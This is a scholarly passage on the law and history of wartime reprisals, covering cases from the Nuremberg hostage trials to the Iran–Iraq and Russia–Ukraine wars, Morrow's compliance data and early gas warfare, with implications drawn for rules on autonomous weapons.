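Two American courts at Nuremberg considered Topola in 1948. One tried Otto Ohlendorf and other leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS and police squads that murdered Jews and others behind the front in the Soviet Union. At Topola the army did the shooting and the security police only supplied victims, but the killings appeared in the Einsatzgruppen's reports, and the judges used them as an example. They held, in the part of the judgment published as the Nuremberg Military Tribunal's *Reprisals*, that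 the victims of a reprisal may be innocent but must be connected closely enough with the offence to share responsibility for it. People already in camps had no such connection. The judges placed the camps "hundreds of miles away", although Šabac and Belgrade are both within about a hundred kilometres of Topola. Killing 2,100 people for 21 also broke the requirement of proportion.

The judges added that "there can be no reprisal against reprisal". If German crimes had provoked Soviet civilians or partisans into breaking the law, Germany could not treat their response as a new violation. Like contrition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule would stop the exchange after one round, but only if both sides agreed about who had broken the law first.

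The court found that Ohlendorf's squad had killed 90,000 people and sentenced him to death. He was hanged in June 1951, as was Paul Blobel, who had commanded a squad in Ukraine. Famous Trials' *Otto Ohlendorf* reports that Blobel, when asked about the killing of 1,160 Jews for ten German soldiers, said that if the two peoples were equal enemies, one would have to discuss "whether one to 116 is a justified ratio of retaliation".

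The other court tried Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other generals who had served in south-eastern Europe and Norway. (Böhme had killed himself in May 1947.) In the judgment, reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges called the killing at Topola "plain murder" and found that it broke several conditions. The people of the town had not taken part in the ambush or sheltered the partisans, and the victims came from somewhere else. No court had examined the case. The number killed was excessive even on the defence's figure of 449, about 20 for each soldier.

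They also held that any order fixing a ratio in advance is unlawful because offences "vary in degree in each particular instance". Their reasoning would also rule out a fixed reprisal programmed in advance.

List had passed the order for 100 deaths per soldier on to his subordinates, though he had not signed it. He had asked for more troops, and the high command had told him to be harsher instead. The judges concluded that Berlin was using terror "as a substitute for additional troops". They also found that the policy failed to achieve its aim, as partisans tortured and killed captured Germans and became crueler as the German measures became more severe. List and one other general received life sentences, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Six more received between seven and twenty years, and the court acquitted two.

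### The Ardeatine Caves

On 23 March 1944 a bomb in Via Rasella in Rome hit a column of German police, killing 32 of them by the end of the day. Hitler's headquarters ordered the army to shoot ten Italians within 24 hours for each dead policeman. The order went through General Eberhard von Mackensen, whose army held the sector, and General Kurt Mälzer, the commandant of Rome, to Herbert Kappler, head of the SS security service in the city.

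The trial report, Legal Tools' *Trial of General von Mackensen and General Maelzer*, recounts that both the army and the police refused to carry out the shooting. Kappler's men did it on 24 March in the Ardeatine Caves, killing 335 people in groups of five. The dead included a boy of fourteen, a man of seventy, someone a court had acquitted, and 57 Jews who had nothing to do with the partisans. Kappler had told the generals that only four of the people selected had any part in the bombing. The death toll exceeded Hitler's ratio. Kappler counted a thirty-third dead policeman, which would have made 330 victims, but the Italian police had sent him 55 prisoners when he asked for 50.

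A British court in Rome convicted von Mackensen and Mälzer and sentenced them to death, but the confirming officer commuted both sentences to life imprisonment. (The heading of the printed report dates the trial to November 1945, but *Fosse Ardeatine Massacre*, a record of the investigations, places it in 1946.) The court gave no reasons, but the report's editors thought it might have found that the Germans had no right to take lives at all, that ten for one was too many, or that the generals were responsible for how Kappler carried out the order.

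The prosecution stressed the condition of proportion, but the killings also broke the requirement to inquire carefully into the facts. Both generals admitted under cross-examination that the investigation of the bombing was unfinished when the shooting took place. The prosecutor conceded that some reprisal would have been lawful and suggested that the Germans could have blown up the houses in Via Rasella.

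The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ardeatine Caves Massacre* describes what happened to the others. Another British court sentenced von Mackensen's superior, Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, to death in 1947, but he was pardoned in 1952. An Italian tribunal sentenced Kappler to life in prison in 1948. In 1977 his wife smuggled him out of a prison hospital to West Germany, where he died the next year.

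### Whether a hostage could ever lawfully be shot

The judges in List's trial condemned what the German army had done, but they did not hold that killing hostages was always a crime. They distinguished hostages, whom an occupier seizes to guarantee a community's future good behaviour, from "reprisal prisoners", whom it kills for offences already committed. Although they called the idea of killing one person for another's crime "a barbarous relic of ancient times", they concluded that the law allowed both kinds of killing as a last resort, partly because British and American manuals appeared to permit them and no treaty expressly forbade them.

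The judges set strict conditions. The occupier first had to try milder measures such as curfews, identity cards and the detention of suspects. It had to announce in advance what it would do and publish the names and addresses of any hostages. It could kill no one if it caught the culprits, or if the local population had not been a party to the offence, "either actively or passively". A court had to confirm that all these conditions were met. The judges admitted that such hearings might become "ritualistic and superficial" in wartime, and they did not require one before an urgent reprisal.

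Wright called the ruling "retrograde". He pointed out that an Allied commission had listed the killing of hostages as a war crime in 1919, as did the 1945 charter of the main Nuremberg tribunal and the statute under which List's judges sat. He argued that only Germany had killed hostages systematically, and that one country's practice cannot create customary law. He added that the judges had not based their conditions on any recognised practice. Another American court at Nuremberg, which tried members of the German high command later in 1948, declined to endorse or reject the ruling. Nobody had tried to meet the conditions in the cases before it, so the killings were "merely terror murders" whether or not the ruling was right.

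Wright had the stronger legal argument. The High Command case exposed a further weakness in the ruling. The ruling's conditions protect nobody if commanders ignore them and the only effective review comes from the victors after the war.

### The shackling dispute

The British and the Germans also retaliated against each other's prisoners, though much more mildly. In August 1942 a largely Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe with orders to tie up captured Germans so that they could not destroy documents. One Canadian gunner, in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind*, described binding a prisoner's thumbs behind his back and looping the cord around his neck. The Germans took nearly 2,000 Canadians prisoner, found the orders, and demanded an apology and a promise never to do it again. The dispute resumed in early October, after British commandos again tied up captives during a small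 raid on the Channel Island of Sark.

At noon on 8 October Germany began shackling prisoners from Dieppe. Berlin radio put the number at 2,500, but Time's *Men in Manacles* reported an official figure of 1,376. Germany threatened to shackle three times as many if Britain retaliated. According to *Nazi Prisoners Shackled*, a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Britain and Canada handcuffed 107 German officers and 1,269 men two days later, a total equal to the official figure.

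Britain was poorly placed for a longer contest of shackling prisoners. The Manawatu Standard (1942) reported that it held 23,000 German prisoners, while Germany held 90,000 British ones. Britain also held 222,000 Italians, but shackling them would have punished the soldiers of a country that had not joined in the shackling.

On 13 October 1942, the British government told Parliament that Germany had broken Article 2 of the 1929 prisoner-of-war convention, which bans reprisals (Hansard, 1942). It said the convention covered men "securely captured" and in the charge of the enemy government, not captives held by soldiers in the middle of a battle. It accused Germany of using prisoners "as if they were hostages", a description that also fitted the Germans whom Britain and Canada had handcuffed three days earlier.

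Britain offered, through neutral Switzerland, to unshackle its prisoners if Germany did the same. By 19 October it had received only a "comprehensive survey of British brutalities", according to press cuttings in the IBCC Digital Archive's *British prisoners in chains* (1942). The Swiss persuaded Canada to stop shackling prisoners on 12 December. The Germans stopped much later, after further British assurances, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. The World War II Multimedia Database gives 408 days in chains for the Canadians, which would mean the shackling ended around 20 November 1943. By then many camps had let the practice lapse. Elmer Cole, a Canadian tank trooper, recalls in Veterans Affairs Canada's *Tied and Chained for 13 Months* that prisoners slipped off their chains and put them back on when a German officer came.

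In reprisal, Britain shackled one prisoner for each one Germany had shackled, but Germany kept its prisoners in chains. When the Allied side stopped first, Germany did not quickly follow. Swiss mediation and a British promise about future conduct ended the dispute, and nothing suggests that handcuffing prisoners in Canada helped. The two governments also disagreed about whether tying prisoners at Dieppe had been a breach at all, so each could regard itself as the injured party.

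### The shootings near Annecy

One wartime reprisal is reputed to have worked. In the summer of 1944 German forces were still executing captured members of the Resistance army, the French Forces of the Interior (FFI), as rebels. General de Gaulle's provisional government protested and threatened reprisals against German prisoners, but the Germans did not recognise that government and rejected the protest. In August many German soldiers surrendered to the Resistance in southern France. The FFI command at Annecy, in the French Alps, learned that the Germans had executed 80 French prisoners and were about to execute more, and decided to shoot 80 Germans. The Red Cross obtained a delay and asked the Germans to treat captured partisans as prisoners of war. After six days without a reply, the FFI shot the 80 men.

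The French killings came closer to meeting the customary conditions for reprisals than the German ones did. The French responded to a real violation, complained first, gave warning, waited, and killed no more people than the Germans had. But the victims were prisoners of war, and the 1929 Geneva Convention prohibited reprisals against them whatever their own army had done.

The historian Claude Barbier's *Crimes de guerre à Habère-Lullin* (2013) treats the shooting of 40 German prisoners in that village on 2 September 1944 as a crime. The usual total of 80 must therefore include others shot elsewhere. The 40 died about a hundred metres from where German police had murdered 25 people after raiding a dance on 26 December 1943. The choice of place suggests that revenge was at least part of the motive.

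Barbier tests the claim, made since 1944, that the shootings at Habère-Lullin secured the release of 1,200 prisoners in Lyon. The shootings cannot have done so, because the Germans gave up Montluc, their main prison in Lyon, on 24 August, nine days before them. The earlier threats may have helped to free the prisoners.

A broader claim is that the Germans executed no more partisans after the reprisal. If that is true of the region around Annecy, the German retreat explains it at least as well as the reprisal does, since the Allies reached Lyon on 3 September. The claim is false for France as a whole. Between September and November the Germans executed 39 captured British commandos in the Vosges mountains, where they also killed resistance fighters and several hundred civilians. In January 1945 they murdered a captured French general, Gustave Mesny, in retribution for the death of a German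 general in French custody. The Annecy case is therefore weak evidence that reprisals against prisoners work, though it is the best evidence from the war.

### Who judged and who died

In all these cases the side that retaliated decided for itself whether the enemy had broken the law, how serious the breach was and what response was fair. Nobody independent reviewed these decisions before people suffered, except at Annecy, where the Red Cross could delay the shootings but not prevent them. This let Böhme present the murder of Jews, whom his government was persecuting anyway, as a response to an ambush by other people. It also let Kappler fill his quota from whoever was in the cells.

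Soldiers further down the chain of command had even less chance to check whether the enemy had committed the alleged violation. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, quoted in the Legal Tools report, observed that any soldier knows he may not kill prisoners, but that if his superiors call the killing a reprisal, he may be unable to find out whether the enemy did what they allege. In 1921 the German Supreme Court acquitted an officer who had torpedoed a British hospital ship, the *Dover Castle*, because his superiors had told him that such sinkings were reprisals for the misuse of hospital ships. The operator of a forbidden autonomous weapon would be in much the same position if a superior described its use as a reprisal.

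Those who died were rarely those who had broken the law. Darcy notes in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals* that international lawyers had already acknowledged this problem in the Oxford manual of 1880, which called reprisals an exception to the rule that the innocent should not suffer for the guilty. Punishing the innocent makes reprisals a poor deterrent as well as an unjust one. When Böhme's men shot camp inmates, the partisans at Topola lost nothing directly, and the victims' relatives gained a reason to join the partisans.

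### What the 1949 Conventions prohibited

The judges in List's trial had written that international agreement on hostages and reprisals was "badly needed", and counted the lack of a treaty as a mitigating circumstance. States supplied one in August 1949. Nahlik, in *Belligerent Reprisals as Seen in the Light of the Diplomatic Conference*, sets out the bans in the four Geneva Conventions:

| Convention | Article | Reprisals prohibited against |
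|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | the wounded and sick on land, medical staff, their buildings and equipment |
| Second | 47 | the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, medical staff, their ships and equipment |
| Third | 13 | prisoners of war |
| Fourth | 33 | civilians in enemy hands, and their property |

Article 34 of the Fourth Convention also prohibits taking hostages, which settles the question that had divided Wright and the judges. None of these articles makes an exception when the enemy has broken the rules first. Jean Pictet of the Red Cross, quoted by Nahlik, praised their "absolute character" and called them "a great victory of humanity". The British jurist Gerald Draper thought that reprisals had become "an excuse for the wholesale and cynical disregard of the law".

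Horror at the war explains much of this, but states also gave up little military advantage by accepting the ban, because prisoners and patients are no longer fighting. Every government could expect some of its own people to be held by the enemy in a future war, and so had reason to want the ban. Switzerland's role in the shackling dispute showed that outsiders could sometimes visit camps and carry complaints, which gave an injured state an alternative to retaliation. A ban on an effective weapon is harder to accept, because a state that keeps its promise may lose soldiers or territory to one that does not.

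The Conventions also left other reprisals open. Denise Bindschedler-Robert, a Swiss jurist, told a conference in 1969 that an injured state could still respond to a breach but "must choose a different form of reprisals". The Fourth Convention mainly protected civilians under occupation or otherwise in the enemy's power, and its ban on reprisals did not cover people living in their own country's cities, within reach of enemy bombers.

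## Attacks on cities: Iran and Iraq, Russia and Ukraine

In 1977 governments extended the ban on reprisals to people living in their own country's cities. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians (Article 51) and against homes, schools and other civilian objects (Article 52). Other articles forbid them against the wounded and medical staff (20), historic monuments and places of worship (53), food and water supplies (54), the natural environment (55), and dams, dykes and nuclear power stations (56). Moir writes in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* that Article 51 passed by 77 votes to one, with sixteen abstentions. France voted against it as "contrary to existing international law".

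The Protocol now has 174 parties, but Iran, Iraq and the United States had not joined it in the 1980s, and Britain ratified it only with reservations.

### The British reservation and the American refusal

Britain's 1998 reservation, described earlier, closely follows the customary conditions for reprisals. Britain promised to warn the enemy, decide at the highest level, keep its measures proportionate, do nothing that the 1949 Conventions prohibit, and notify the Protecting Powers, the neutral states that look after each side's interests in wartime. But the reservation opens by accepting the articles only "on the basis that" any enemy will "itself scrupulously observe" them. This opening is worded in terms of reciprocity, whereas the later conditions treat reprisals as a way to enforce the law.

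Only Britain's reservation unequivocally claims a right to take reprisals against civilians. Four other states made vaguer statements. Italy and Germany said they would react to serious and systematic violations "with all means admissible under international law", and Egypt used similar words. France reserved the right to use the means it considers indispensable to protect its civilians, "in conformity with international law". Moir points out that these statements leave open whether international law permits reprisals against civilians at all. Germany and Egypt have since treated the ban on such reprisals as customary law, and French military manuals prohibit them.

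The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it. George Aldrich, who led the American delegation in Geneva, recalled that by 1981 reprisals were the only contentious issue left inside the government. Sofaer objected in 1987 that the ban removes a deterrent. He feared that an enemy could deliberately attack American civilians while the law forbade the United States to reply in kind. He accepted that Washington might choose not to retaliate, for political or humanitarian reasons, but wanted enemies to know that it could. *Criminalizing reprisals against the natural environment* (Gillett, 2023) quotes a blunter objection from the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who wrote that expecting a victim to turn the other cheek "sounds more like an exercise in theology" than in law.

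The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye are not parties to Protocol I, but all of them joined the 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, which forbids directing those weapons at civilians "by way of reprisals". They accepted a ban on reprisals for one class of weapon even though they refused a general ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar ban.

### Whether the ban binds everyone

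If the ban on reprisals against civilians is also customary law, it binds states that never joined the Protocol, and states cannot avoid it through a reservation. Rule 146 of the ICRC study, as quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, covers only "persons protected by the Geneva Conventions", which leaves out most civilians in their own country. The ICRC doubts that a wider customary ban has formed, but finds it equally hard to assert that a right to such reprisals still exists based on the practice of so few states.

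Moir thinks the wider ban is more likely than not customary law. One argument starts from Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions and sets minimum rules for civil wars. It forbids violence against people taking no active part in the fighting "at any time and in any place whatsoever", which seems to rule out reprisals. The International Court of Justice has held that these minimum rules also apply in wars between states. It would be odd if a government could bomb foreign civilians in reprisal but not its own. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, calls this a very thin basis for a customary rule. Moir answers that the contrary practice is even thinner, since only Britain and the United States have objected consistently.

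Some of Moir's evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2007 the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution that mentioned the ban, while Britain, France and 21 states outside the Protocol voted for it. But that was a long resolution on the rights of the child, so the votes are poor evidence of the law on reprisals.

Moir concludes that the United States and Britain are persistent objectors, meaning states that opposed a rule from its beginning and so are not bound by it. Scott Sagan and his Stanford colleague Weiner argued in *International Security* in 2021 that the ban now binds the United States. Ford, a former State Department official, rebuts their case in *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* (2021). By his account, they argued that Washington had in effect withdrawn its objections, but they relied on official statements made before the government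 had explained those objections. They also cited nuclear guidance of 2013 and 2020, under which the United States will not intentionally target civilians. Ford replies that this is the ordinary rule and that a reprisal is by definition an exception to it. He also points to army legal handbooks, which have set out the traditional doctrine in every edition since 2001.

Ford has the stronger argument on the narrow question, because a government that has kept teaching the doctrine to its own lawyers has not withdrawn its objection. His argument does not affect Moir's view that the ban binds almost everyone else.

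### The war of the cities

The war between Iran and Iraq is the best test of the American claim that the threat of retaliation protects civilians, because neither country had joined the Protocol and each could hit the other's towns.

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and soon began firing missiles at Iranian towns. It justified many of its later attacks on cities as reprisals, often citing Iranian shelling of Iraqi border towns. It is less clear whether Iran also claimed a right of reprisal. The judges in *Kupreškić* counted only Iraq as having done so, while Moir thinks Iran may have too. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, both governments had condemned all reprisals against civilians.

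Outside bodies rejected reprisal as a justification. In May 1983 the ICRC announced that Iraq's indiscriminate attacks were "inadmissible", all the more so because Iraq had declared some of them to be reprisals. In October the Security Council called on both sides to stop all military operations against civilian targets.

On 5 June 1984 an air attack on Baneh, a town in western Iran, killed many civilians and set off what the UN Secretary-General called "retaliatory and counter-retaliatory attacks". Four days later he wrote to the presidents of Iran and Iraq. Within days both governments agreed to stop attacking purely civilian areas, and small UN teams went to Baghdad and Tehran to investigate complaints. The truce lasted about nine months, with breaches.

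The truce protecting civilian areas in Iran and Iraq broke down in March 1985. Iraqi aircraft bombed a steel works at Ahvaz, Iran shelled the city of Basra, and both sides were soon attacking each other's capitals. The two governments could disagree about whether a steel works in a city counted as a civilian area. Iraq could describe the Ahvaz bombing as an ordinary military strike and the shelling of Basra as the first breach, while Iran could describe the shelling as a reply. The result was much like the alternating retaliation that a single mistake sets off between two tit-for-tat players.

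The worst exchange came in 1988. Iraq bombed a refinery in Tehran at the end of February, Iran fired missiles at Baghdad, and Iraq answered with Soviet Scud missiles that its engineers had modified to reach Tehran. By 20 April, Iraq had fired about 190 missiles, most of them at Tehran, and Iran had fired between 70 and 80. The Iraqi missiles killed roughly 2,000 people, and more than a million left Tehran. The Security Council condemned the attacks on civilian targets in March and insisted that both sides stop. In July, Iran accepted a ceasefire for the whole war.

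Iraq's claim that its attacks on Iranian cities were reprisals fails mainly because of their purpose. Since 1982 Iran had refused to make peace while Saddam Hussein remained in power, and Iraq attacked cities largely to make it give in. A campaign to force an end to the war does not qualify as a reprisal, even if every raid followed an Iranian bombardment. Iraq also cannot claim that its attacks after June 1984 were a last resort, because the Secretary-General had shown that he could arrange a truce in days. Iraq did sometimes name the cities it was about to hit, which helps its case on the requirement of warning. But it fired more than twice as many missiles as Iran in 1988, so it is hard to argue that its attacks were proportionate.

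The record also counts against the American argument about deterrence. Iran and Iraq both retaliated for years without making civilians in either country safe. Supporters of reprisal might correctly reply that by 1988 Iran had too few missiles to deter Iraq. They might add that the pain of mutual bombing made both governments willing to accept the 1984 truce, which may also be true. But it took a letter from a third party to bring about that truce, much as it took Swiss mediation to end the shackling dispute.

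Lawyers also disagree about what the outside reaction proved. Greenwood argues that the UN and the ICRC were making humanitarian appeals rather than stating existing law. Moir replies that the Security Council consists of states, including Britain and the United States. In 1986 a British diplomat told the Council that both sides were ignoring "their obligations relating to the protection of civilian populations". Moir takes this as evidence that Britain thought custom banned such reprisals. A simpler reading is that custom forbids attacks on civilians in general and Britain did not think these attacks met the conditions for an exception.

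Iraq changed its position. In 1997 its defence ministry said that reprisals must be limited to purely military targets, and in 2010 Iraq joined the Protocol.

### Russia and Ukraine: the bridge and the power grid

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol I, and neither made a reservation like Britain's. A reprisal against civilians or civilian objects is therefore unlawful for both of them, even if it meets the customary conditions. Moir finds that neither government has unambiguously called an attack on the other's civilians a reprisal, or argued that the Protocol does not apply. They have spoken of retaliation instead.

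On 8 October 2022 a truck bomb damaged the bridge that links Russia to occupied Crimea. Two days later Russia fired more than 80 missiles at Kyiv and other cities, many of them at power stations and substations, and killed about twenty people. President Vladimir Putin presented the strikes as a response to Ukrainian terrorism and threatened harsher ones if the attacks continued. Gillett lists this among several occasions when Russian leaders reportedly invoked reprisals, including a statement by Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, after drones struck Moscow.

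Even without the Protocol's ban, the Russian claim would have failed. The bridge carried supplies to Russian troops in southern Ukraine, so it was probably a lawful target, although the explosion also killed civilians. Without a breach of IHL, Russia had no grounds for a reprisal. Russia made no formal demand before firing, and the two days between the explosion and the strikes left Ukraine little time to meet one. Strikes on a country's electricity supply are also hard to justify as proportionate to the damage to one bridge. Putin met the requirement of authority, as Martić had, but Kadyrov, who governs one region, could not have.

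Russia's better legal argument is that power stations supplying the army are military objectives, which would make the strikes ordinary attacks rather than reprisals. But in 2024 judges of the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officers and officials, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system that began on 10 October 2022. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had hit civilian objects, and that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive even at sites that might have been military objectives.

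The same thing happened in June 2025. Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers on their airfields, and Russia described its next large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities as a response to terrorist acts. Bombers are lawful targets, so again the Ukrainian attack was not a violation that could justify a reprisal.

### "Symmetrical responses" in 2025

In March 2025, after American mediation, Russia and Ukraine each agreed to stop striking the other's energy sites for thirty days. Each accused the other of violations almost daily, and in April Russia announced that the pause had expired. When Putin declared a short Easter truce that year, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine would act symmetrically, holding fire if Russia did and striking if Russia struck. In the autumn, as Russia attacked the grid more heavily, he warned that if Moscow tried to black out Kyiv,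 it should expect blackouts too.

Zelensky's Easter offer was close to pure tit-for-tat, including the promise to stop, which people tend to forget. Most of what it threatened was lawful, since Ukraine can attack Russian troops, depots or airfields without justifying it as a reprisal. The threat of blackouts is legally more doubtful. If the power stations supply mainly civilians, the Protocol forbids attacking them whatever Russia has done, and Ukraine would have to show that each one was a military objective.

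Much of the violence against civilians in this war is unrelated to retaliation. In the Lieber Institute's *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Gavin Logan and Kevin Coble describe Russian drone operators chasing commuters, pensioners and ambulances around the city of Kherson, and count more than 9,500 drone strikes there since the previous July. They conclude that the attacks broke the ban on attacking civilians and probably the separate ban on violence meant to spread terror. Investigators suspected that some units were attacking residents to train new operators, and reciprocity does little to restrain attacks made for that purpose.

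### Romani's thesis and Bílková's objection

Romani's theory, introduced earlier, fits much of what governments said in these two wars. In the Lieber Institute series he adds that when the two sides read a rule differently, retaliation can be the only way for them to reach a common standard. He cites Julius Stone and, in one phase of his thought, Hersch Lauterpacht, who concluded from the world wars that retaliatory breaches could change outdated rules. On this view, belligerents learn as they fight which targets the other side is offering to spare.

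The truce of 1984 and the energy pause of 2025 both support him. In each case the two sides bargained over a category of target, each agreed to restrain itself if the other did, and they then disagreed over which targets the category included. The missile exchange of 1988 fits his idea of parity. Until that year Iran's missiles could reach Baghdad but Iraq's could not reach Tehran. Iraq's new missiles reversed the imbalance.

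Bílková replies, also for the Lieber Institute, that the theory turns a fact about war into a principle of law. The two wars also strongly support her objection that the protection of civilians would then depend on a bargain. The energy pause treated sparing power stations as a concession that could expire after thirty days, although the Protocol already protected the civilian ones permanently. In Kherson, Russian social media posts claimed that all vehicles were legitimate targets and advised people to move about less. The posts could be read as proposing a new standard of conduct, but the people of Kherson had not agreed to negotiate one. The parity of 1988 consisted of about 190 missiles on one side and fewer than 80 on the other, and the people under attack had no say in that balance.

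Romani anticipated some of this criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Concluding Thoughts*. He denies that describing reprisals accurately means approving of them, and writes that in the vast majority of cases tit-for-tat is the opposite of a good thing. He adds that the enforcement view may itself have made reprisals easier to justify by giving them the respectable purpose of upholding the law. He recommends that states clarify unsettled rules and set up channels through which enemies can discuss how to interpret them during a war.

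Bílková's objection does not rule out that recommendation, because a government can adopt it without accepting that retaliation creates law. The 1984 truce shows the recommendation's value and limits. UN teams on the spot could investigate a complaint, but they could not settle whether a steel works was a civilian target, a question no one had settled beforehand. A treaty on autonomous weapons will contain terms at least as disputable, such as how much human control is enough. The parties would do better to agree on examples in peacetime than to learn from each other's strikes how they interpret the terms.

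### Morrow's count of violations

Two wars cannot show whether retaliation upholds rules in general. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, looked for a pattern across every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other. He and a team of researchers scored how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, poison gas and aerial bombing. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case, and German treatment of French prisoners is another. The scores combine how serious the violations were with how often they happened, and the researchers used them to class each case as full compliance, high compliance, low compliance or noncompliance.

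Of the 947 cases for which the team found evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low and 6 percent none. The two enemies in a pair usually behaved alike. Their compliance was at the same level in 54 percent of cases and within one level in 93 percent. The exact matches are better evidence that the two sides' conduct was related. Given the overall frequencies, unrelated conduct would produce an exact match in only about a third of cases, but would put the two sides within one level of each other in about three quarters.

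One side's conduct followed the other's between 28 and 162 percent more strongly where both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty than in the remaining cases. Reciprocity was weakest, and overall conduct worst, where only one side had ratified. Democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty, even if the enemy had not. Without ratification they behaved worse than other states, partly because democracies carried out most of the century's large bombing campaigns and no treaty on aerial bombing ever came into force. Morrow's earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that ratification alone did not change how non-democracies behaved.

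The subject of a rule mattered more for compliance than anything else Morrow measured. The table ranks eight subjects from best to worst compliance and lists who he thinks is in a position to break each rule.

| Rank | Subject | Who can break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | commanders who issue the weapons |
| 2 | Armistices and ceasefires | local commanders |
| 3 | Conduct at sea | ship captains |
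| 4 | Aerial bombing | pilots |
| 5 | Cultural property | individual soldiers |
| 6 | Treatment of the wounded | individual soldiers |
| 7 | Prisoners of war | individual soldiers |
| 8 | Treatment of civilians | individual soldiers |

Morrow's explanation is the problem of mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Any soldier can kill a prisoner against orders, and the enemy cannot tell whether the government approved, so retaliation may punish a state that was trying to comply. Nobody can fire gas shells unless the command has supplied them, so an enemy that suffers a gas attack knows whom to hold responsible. (He left out the ninth subject, declarations of war, because a state cannot reciprocate one.)

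If the pattern holds, retaliation could support some kinds of rules on autonomous weapons better than others. Only commanders can issue such weapons, so a ban on possessing or deploying a certain type would resemble the rule on gas. A rule on how to use permitted weapons, such as keeping them away from towns, would depend on many operators and on software that makes its own errors. That would make it resemble the rules on civilians, which have the worst record.

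Retaliation also tends to be fast. Once one side committed a first violation, there was about a five in six chance that the other would commit one on the same subject within five days, and a 95 percent chance within a month. Five days is hardly long enough to investigate, protest, warn and wait, so few of these responses can have been lawful reprisals. Some may not have been responses, because first violations cluster in the opening weeks of wars and, as Morrow concedes, the second side's motive cannot be inferred from dates alone.

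He found little sign that states retaliate across subjects, for example by bombing civilians because the enemy had mistreated prisoners. Of 28 possible links between one side's conduct on one subject and the other side's conduct on another, only one was statistically significant at the usual level, about what chance would produce. The law allows reprisals that differ in kind from the original breach, but states seem mostly to answer in kind. This fits Romani's account better than the orthodox one, because a government that wanted equality would do what the enemy had done, while one that only wanted to restore compliance would use whatever pressure worked.

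Morrow concludes that reciprocity enforces the laws of war, though it "is not a tit-for-tat process", because responses seldom match the violation closely. His evidence supports a weaker claim, that enemies tend to behave alike. He admits that when both sides obeyed a rule, the scores cannot show whether they did so for fear of retaliation or would have obeyed anyway. Each score also covers a whole war, so the data do not show which side was responding to the other. His conclusion that states respond more strongly to clear violations fits poorly with his own estimates, in which clarity made no difference when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

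Chilton reviewed Morrow's finished book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), in *Gaming the Laws of War*. Chilton admired its ambition but found it hard to follow how Morrow had tested each hypothesis. Chilton also doubted how far the results apply to later wars, since almost every state has now ratified the main treaties and most wars are civil wars. The book's best-known example is the treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, against 57 percent of Soviet ones, and Morrow attributes the difference to the Soviet Union's failure to ratify the prisoner-of-war treaty. But Hitler planned the eastern campaign as a war of annihilation, so ratification is unlikely to have saved many of the Soviet prisoners.

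Chilton argues that if ratification works by revealing which limits a state is willing to accept, advocates should put more effort into negotiating new treaties, for instance on drones or cyberattacks, and should not pressure reluctant governments into joining them. A forced signature would mislead the other parties about what to expect. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would leave many pairs of possible enemies with only one side committed, and Morrow found the worst conduct in such pairs.

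## Poison gas, from reprisal in 1915 to the ban of 1993

Chemical weapons had the best compliance record of the eight subjects Morrow ranked, and states have tried all three kinds of rule on them. In 1915 armies answered gas with gas under the customary law of reprisal. After 1925 most of the great powers in effect promised not to use gas first, and since 1993 nearly every state has accepted an unconditional ban. Chemical weapons are the closest comparison for a new weapon, although the comparison fails at some important points.

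### Ypres and Loos

In 1899 delegates at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and lapsed if a state that was not a party joined the fighting. It did not cover how a victim could respond to a breach, so customary law governed that question.

France used tear gas in 1914, to little effect, and Germany tried irritants that winter. On 22 April 1915 German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine over the French lines. The men in its path died or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but the Germans had too few reserves to exploit it.

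German officials argued that the enemy had used gas first and that a cylinder was not a projectile. The second point was true, but the Hague rules also banned poison, so the wording of the 1899 declaration did not settle the question. The claim of reprisal was weak because Germany gave no warning and because chlorine kills, while tear gas mostly irritates. The motive also counts against the claim. Legro (1994) notes in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that a sceptical German army agreed to try gas because others argued that it would break the deadlock in the trenches.

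Britain had a better case for calling its use of gas a reprisal, since it was answering a real breach and the government made the decision after the army asked for the means to reply. At Loos on 25 September 1915, British troops released about 140 tonnes of chlorine, some of which blew back on them. But the army used the gas to open an offensive for which it had too few shells, and there is little sign that Britain meant to stop if Germany did. Germany introduced phosgene in December 1915 and mustard gas in 1917. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) attributes more than half of all gas casualties in the First World War to mustard. The Red Cross appealed to both sides in February 1918 to give up gas, but they went on using it until the armistice.

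### How reservations made a ban into no first use

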